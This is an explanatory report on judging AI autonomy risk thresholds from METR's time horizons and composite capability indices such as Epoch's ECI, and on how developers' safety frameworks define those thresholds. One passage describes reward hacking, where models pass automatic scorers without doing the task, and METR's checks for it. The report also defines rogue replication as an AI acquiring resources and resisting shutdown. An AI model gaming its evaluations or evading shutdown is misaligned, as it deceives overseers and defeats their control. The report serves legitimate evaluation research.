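# Judging autonomy risk thresholds from time horizons and capability indices

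## What the autonomy thresholds say and what a common scale is

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by an AI developer, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or reassess risk. Autonomy thresholds concern two dangers. One is AI research automation, in which AI does some or all of the work of AI research and development, which may make AI improve faster than people can prepare for. The other is autonomous replication, in which an AI system acquires resources and runs copies of itself without human help. To judge how close a model is to posing either danger, developers and outside evaluators often place it on a single scale of general ability, then reason from its position or from how fast scores rise across successive models.

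METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used this reasoning in November 2025 to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 2 hours 42 minutes, a length known as the model's 50% time horizon. On aggressive assumptions, METR projected that the horizon would still be under 20 hours six months later. It judged that too short for either danger and concluded that the risk was low unless the trend broke.

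The figure of 2 hours 42 minutes comes from a suite of mostly software tasks. Using it to support a claim about replication or automated research requires some account of what those activities demand and a reason to think the figure is relevant to them.

### What a crossing sets in motion

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

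Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with a stricter policy, which committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has treated the strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model over the AI research threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic then publishes a risk report with significant redactions, outside reviewers must see the full text and comment on it publicly. Crossing the threshold therefore mostly obliges Anthropic to argue its case and disclose information. It commits to delaying development only in particular competitive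 situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model.

### Jobs and rates

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in either of two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

For the second limb to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities progressing at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that still greater acceleration looks likely.

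Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, because the gains multiply. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The February 2026 wording allowed both readings, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers noticed.

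In July, Anthropic also decided not to count the threshold as crossed if overall progress holds steady or slows, even if AI tools keep it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. In the changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's rate clause with those of the other two large developers. OpenAI's clause describes a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's, from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), describes, without giving a number, AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after developers have used the model to speed up their work. OpenAI also names a job, superhuman research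 scientist, but the online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for telling when a model could do that job.

METR's working definition of AI research automation is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help, or that otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. The tenfold figure is an uplift, the factor by which AI increases what a researcher gets done, and it does not convert in any simple way into Anthropic's doubling of progress.

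Autonomous replication has largely dropped out of the developers' thresholds. Anthropic had a replication threshold in 2023 but demoted it in October 2024 to a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation, because it no longer thought that replication at the levels first considered called for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of its policy has no replication entry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI lists replication as a research category, for dangers that are still poorly understood, rather than as a category it tracks. METR still treats it as one of its two main threats, under the name "rogue replication". Its definition sets no rate and requires only that an AI be able to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and keep those resources from being shut down.

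Unlike a job threshold, which concerns what a model can do, a rate threshold concerns progress over a period, to which several models, a budget and a growing staff all contribute. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met the rate threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies a release), Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

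Not everyone accepts the timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) objected to the decision on the newer model.

### Numbers without an instrument

An outsider checking any of these clauses would not know what to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"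 without defining them in measurable terms.

The scores reflect whether a written commitment exists, not its quality. They predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the rewrite did not close this gap. Anthropic states in version 3.4 that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed. The part of its threshold that concerns rate is set at two, but there is no instrument for measuring that rate.

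Anterola and colleagues propose an instrument. Their shared threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They would measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public composite index run by the research organization Epoch AI, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. If a company's newest record-setting model has score Cₙ and release date tₙ, its rate of improvement over the previous record-setter is

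rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁).

The company crosses the threshold when rₙ / r₀ is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart. If releases are closer together than that, the comparison uses an earlier model. The baseline r₀ is the slope over a fixed past period, such as 2024, because a baseline that moved with the data would rise with any steady acceleration and could hide a break in the trend.

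The figure of five comes from OpenAI's clause, which requires five times the normal pace of progress for three months. Anthropic's requires twice the normal pace for a year. Both amount to twelve months of extra progress, since the first gives fifteen months of progress in three and the second gives twenty-four in twelve. OpenAI's version requires that surplus in a quarter of the time, so it takes a more capable AI to trigger it, and Anterola and colleagues adopt it as the minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. This minimum is very permissive, because a company whose AI drove progress at four times the trend, year after year, would never reach it, though it would meet Anthropic's threshold within the first year.

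Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. This ratio is too low to count as a crossing under the formula, but it exceeds the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges gains above the earlier trend and attributes them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. On these figures, the model stayed under Anthropic's threshold because of a judgment about causes, and the shared formula has no term for causes. Anterola and colleagues defend the omission partly on the ground that faster progress raises other risks whatever its origin.

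### What a common scale is

A common scale is a single number line on which evaluators can place models that took different tests. Suppose one model solves 70% of a set of coding problems and another solves 40% of a different, harder set. An evaluator can't tell from the percentages alone which model is more able. But if a few other models have tried both sets, their results show how much harder the second set is, and the evaluator can then place all the models on one line. Composite indices work roughly this way and give scores in abstract points. They include the public ECI, Anthropic's own version (the AECI), which adds internal benchmarks and does not match the public index point for point, and Google DeepMind's internal General Capability Index (GCI). The time horizon is instead based on how long each task takes a skilled human, so its unit is hours.

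Evaluators want a common scale partly because developers rely on different tests, many of them private, and partly because a test stops separating strong models from stronger ones once models solve nearly everything in it. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete and objectively scored threshold tests, which left the company with reports from its own staff and with performance trends that it called "highly noisy and backward-looking". A scale that pools many tests can add new ones as models saturate the old ones, so evaluators can use it to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

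The policies also encourage the habit. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its preset tests and instead asked for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which naturally makes people want a scale to measure the distance.

None of the thresholds above is stated in hours or index points. An early Anthropic autonomy benchmark came close, with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anterola and colleagues' proposal would come even closer if a developer adopted it. For now, anyone who uses a common scale to judge whether a model has reached a threshold has to work out which value on the scale corresponds to that threshold.

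### The two arguments

Developers usually judge autonomy risk in two ways, and they often combine the conclusions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated research as low because the model remains well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and because its effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends.

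The argument from level infers from a model's score that the model is below, near or above a threshold. In the form that clears a model, its premises are these:

- **L1.** The model's score on the common scale is *s*, within a known margin of error.
- **L2.** The score limits what the model can do at the dangerous work, so that a model with a low score will not manage that work by some route the tests missed.
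- **L3.** The dangerous work requires a score of at least *T*.
- **L4.** Even with allowance for error, and for the progress expected before the next assessment, *s* stays below *T*.

It follows that neither the model nor its successors in that period will reach the threshold. The translation happens in L3, and the value of *T* is a matter of judgment. METR judged that a horizon under 20 hours falls short. Showing that a model has *reached* a threshold takes more than reversing L4. A high score would have to be sufficient for the dangerous work, and a model could score above *T* while lacking a skill the work requires.

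The argument from pace starts from a change in how fast scores rise, and infers that AI is or is not speeding up AI research:

- **P1.** Equal steps on the index stand for equal amounts of progress, at the bottom of the scale and at the top.
- **P2.** The slope over some earlier period shows how fast capabilities grow without significant help from AI.
- **P3.** The recent slope is *R* times the earlier one. This is the slope ratio.
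- **P4.** Other causes, such as more computing power or more staff, neither produce the change in slope nor cancel it out.

If *R* is large, the conclusion is that AI is accelerating AI research, and at a ratio of two Anthropic's second limb becomes relevant. If *R* is close to one, the conclusion is that AI is not accelerating it. This reassuring conclusion depends on the second half of P4, because a slowdown from other causes could hide a large contribution from AI. Since its July 2026 revision, Anthropic does not count such hidden acceleration toward its rate limb, so a steady slope can keep that limb unmet while AI does a large and growing share of the research. A steady slope also doesn't show whether a model could do a particular job, such as autonomous replication, wherever that is still defined.

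## How a time horizon is computed and where it stops being informative

The argument from level starts with a score and its margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates both for the time horizon.

### The tasks and the people

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six were single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks that take a person one minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Every task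 had an automatic scorer, so the suite contained only work whose result a program can check.

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they could. These "baseliners" generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for instance, is two hours. Failed attempts are excluded, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human time.

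### From runs to a curve

Each model attempts every task several times, because it can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Each run is marked as a pass or a fail. RE-Bench tasks are scored on a scale, so a run passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

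Success falls as tasks get longer. In early 2025 the best models passed almost every task that took people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports. METR summarizes the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Length is the only feature of a task that the formula uses. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and b that make the model's observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that 20 variants of one exercise don't dominate the result.

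METR put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula and solving for b gives

b = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 1.39 / 2.45 ≈ 0.57.

An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings longer than GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, and the formula gives the model about a 26% chance of completing it. For a 40-hour task, which is 4.1 doublings longer than the horizon, the chance is about 9%, though this estimate extends the curve past the suite's longest task, which takes 30 hours. The chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, passing 50% at the horizon, and a model can still succeed at some tasks well beyond it. The headline figure may also make a model seem much more dependable than it is. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons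 were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

If GPT-5 has a 26% chance of passing an eight-hour task, it could pass any given one about one time in four, or it could always pass a quarter of them and never pass the rest. According to METR, the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same clustering across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A model can therefore be entirely reliable on a particular task far longer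 than its horizon, which matters if that task is dangerous.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer steps. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

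### The trend, and what new tasks did to it

The horizons of the best models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They were more confident in this doubling time than in any one model's horizon, because much of the error is common to all models. For example, if the four-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon is too long, but the doubling time barely changes.

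In January METR (2026) released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total number of tasks to 228. It also moved the tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

When METR tested the same models on its new tasks, many of their time horizons changed. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not rerun the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably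 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Inferring an acceleration in AI progress from this chart therefore requires first ruling out a change in the tasks as the cause.

### The ceiling

To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by February 2026 it was running out of them. After joining METR, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

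| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

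The first five rows are METR's January figures for Time Horizon 1.1, and the last is Cotra's.

METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new suite of tasks at random from the original, with repeats allowed, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Opus 4.6, the interval extends to 66 hours, far beyond the longest task of 30 hours, because some draws leave out most of the few hard tasks that the model fails. With hardly any failures left among the long tasks, the fitted curve does not fall to 50% until well past the end of the suite.

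The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is nearly 16 months of progress, so the test could not distinguish models that were more than a year apart on the trend. The interval also includes 20 hours, and METR had judged three months earlier that a horizon below 20 hours was too short for either autonomy danger. Given the uncertainty, the time horizon could no longer show that the leading public model was below that bound.

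When there are few failures on long tasks, better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. In a March research note, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Until that month, METR's software also contained a mistake that flattened the slopes, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

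A few tasks can matter just as much. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from five RE-Bench problems, out of 228 tasks in total. Opus 4.6 passed four of the five far more often than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at optimization problems, which make up most of RE-Bench.

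METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. New measurements had to wait for longer tasks and for the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the result as about one work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

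Longer tasks may not extend the scale indefinitely, because past a certain length a task may be little more than a collection of shorter ones. Cotra points out that people routinely break a project of many months into pieces, but can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several workers because each step depends on the last. In the extreme case, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since someone has to divide up the project and keep track of the whole, but that it might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects. To the extent that it does, a model would not need a one-year horizon to do a year's work, and the risk threshold would have to be lower.

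### Cheating, budgets and scaffolds

A model can satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore the suspect runs. Each undetected cheat makes the horizon too long. Rescoring a cheat as a failure can make it too short, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had not been easier. Near the ceiling, the estimate depends on a few long tasks, so a few of these decisions can change it substantially. METR revised or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were easy to cheat on.

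Each run also has a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the limit before it finishes fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more, so a limit that is too low can make the model look less capable than it is. For a safety assessment, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it, since a developer or a thief with plenty of computing power could let the model run for longer than the evaluator did. METR checks whether the limits were sufficient before it publishes.

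The scaffold also affects the horizon, though the size of its effect is hard to separate from chance. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under METR's old software to 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found o3's drop statistically significant and took it as evidence that o3 had performed slightly better with the old scaffold. These changes are well within the published intervals.

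### Whose hours?

Baseliners have not seen a task before they attempt it, and people who already know a project work much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same gap between contractors and maintainers held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to about seven to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

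METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. It argues that timing people who are new to the tasks is fair because the models are new to them too, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. This is reasonable for a benchmark but less helpful for judging AI research automation, because the AI would have to replace researchers who have worked on the same code and experiments for months.

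The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, and correcting for this might shorten the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, since people who give up or run out of time are often working on tasks that take longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. It could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time as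 well.

The time a task takes a person also does not consistently predict how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial puzzles are easy for people but hard for AI, while AI quickly does some work that would take a person extremely long. Within METR's own suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are harder for AI overall, but that difficulty barely rises with length between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

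Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and the results, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart may track some general ability at software work quite well, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, and anyone using the scale to judge the autonomy thresholds now has to rely on that range.

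### Clean tasks and messy work

The most sweeping published criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI performance in their own research work. At 80% success, Naam finds horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores instead of using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

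METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. Horizons in other fields also differ widely from those in software. Kwa and colleagues had already rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones.

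That finding supports the trend in time horizons more than their values in hours. The argument from level depends on those values, but an error in this direction does less harm when the argument is used to conclude that a model is below a threshold. If models are worse at real work than at METR's tasks, a low score overstates how close they are to doing the dangerous work, so the conclusion that they can't do it has more support than the score alone suggests. By the same reasoning, a high score is weak evidence that a model has reached a threshold.

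A measured time horizon can also understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly. Either project would take one person many weeks or months, and the longest measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on software work of that kind in March 2026. A short measured horizon is therefore much less reassuring about dangerous work that someone could specify that precisely.

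## How composite indices put many benchmarks on one scale

A composite index uses models' scores on existing benchmarks to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who sat different exams. The index doesn't require human completion times, whereas to extend the time horizon, METR has to find or estimate how long people need for tasks that may take them weeks.

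Item response theory gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. A student has a one-half chance of answering correctly when ability equals difficulty, and the chance rises as ability moves further above difficulty. We don't know these numbers at the start, but each answer is evidence about both, because a question that good students miss is probably hard, and a student who gets hard questions right is probably good. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the students' answers.

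METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results. Under item response theory, a task that takes people an hour but that every AI fails is therefore harder than a task that takes people a day but that every AI passes.

### The model behind the ECI

The public index run by Epoch AI, the ECI, rests on a model that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The expected score of model m on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

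score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks lack question-level results. For MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, they use one score per model.

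In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the ECI, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

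For a model scoring around 50%, one more ECI point adds two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI. At 98%, it adds less than half a percentage point on either. A benchmark that a model nearly solves or almost completely fails therefore provides very little information about the model's strength. An index relies on benchmarks where scores fall between these extremes, so its builders have to keep adding harder ones as models improve.

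### Linking models that share no test

In a hypothetical example, an old model has a score only on benchmark X, a new model has one only on benchmark Y, and a third model, the bridge, has scores on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | no result |
| Bridge | 75% | 25% |
| New model | no result | 60% |

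Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a benchmark from the score p:

C_m − D_b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α_b

The bridge model scored 75% on X, which places it 11.0 points above X, and 25% on Y, which places it 11.0 points below Y. Y is therefore 22.0 points harder than X. The old model scored 60% on X and the new model scored 60% on Y, so each is 4.1 points above the benchmark it took. The new model is therefore 22.0 points more capable than the old one, although their scores are the same and they have no benchmark in common.

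The result depends heavily on the bridge model. If it had scored 35% on Y, perhaps because someone ran it with better tools, the gap between the old and new models would shrink to 17.2 points. Every other model with a score only on Y would also drop 4.8 points relative to the old model. Such errors tend to average out when there are many bridge models, but with only one or two, a single odd result can shift the scores of a whole generation of models.

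The example also took the slopes as given, but in practice they have to be estimated from the same data, and one bridge is not enough for that. If Y had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the new model would be about 19 points above the bridge, but with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it would be only about 7 points above. A second model with results on both benchmarks would help determine Y's slope, because its distance from the first on X shows how many points should separate them on Y.

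### The zero and the unit

Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at zero and its slope at one. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, the ECI, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. It is disputed whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

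Because the index fixes the scores of two models, those scores have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. If new results suggest that the two anchors lie further apart than Epoch AI had thought, the rescaling still puts them 20 points apart and shrinks the distances between all other models to match. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents only a "rough plan" to keep the two scores fixed as benchmarks are added. Anyone who wrote a capability threshold in ECI points would therefore have to specify the version of the index. A slope ratio is safer in this respect, because rescaling changes both slopes by the same factor.

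In data from Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval covers a little under three months of progress at that rate, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covered nearly 16 months. This comparison somewhat overstates the index's advantage in precision, because METR reports 95% intervals and Opus 4.6 was close to the ceiling of its test, both of which widen the time horizon's interval. The ECI's interval also leaves out any uncertainty about whether one number can describe a model and whether the index uses the right benchmarks.

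### Missing results

Most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would hold. They fitted the formula only to these scores, rather than filling the gaps with zeros or guesses, which left about five scores for each number they estimated. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and varying this cutoff made little difference.

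Epoch AI has since tightened the rule to require at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so near-perfect results on old tests alone don't qualify a model. It has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model with few informative results will generally get a wide range. When a benchmark has little data, its estimated slope relies more on the typical slope of the other benchmarks.

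Missing results don't distort a model's score as long as the model would do about as well, for its capability, on the missing tests as on the ones it was given. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A Claude model with results mainly from coding tests would therefore score too high on the index, and a developer could raise its model's score by publishing only its best results.

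The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because almost no models do well on them. Most of their scores lie at the flat bottom of the curve, where a benchmark that is slightly too hard and one that is far too hard produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. The index also relies on these benchmarks to separate the strongest models once models have solved the older tests.

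The formula also doesn't adjust for overlap between benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles the weight of its questions without adding information about the models. An index with ten coding benchmarks and one planning benchmark would mostly measure coding. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the 38 they used probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

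### How much one number predicts

A single capability score predicts benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The score also tracks the time horizon. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a formula, then tested it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes, it is

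horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon for the models held back for testing. Most single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified had no predictive value, even though METR's tasks are mostly software. Putting Ho and colleagues' capability scores into the formula gives horizons close to those METR published in January 2026 for some models and far from them for others.

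| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's January figure |
|---|---|---|---|
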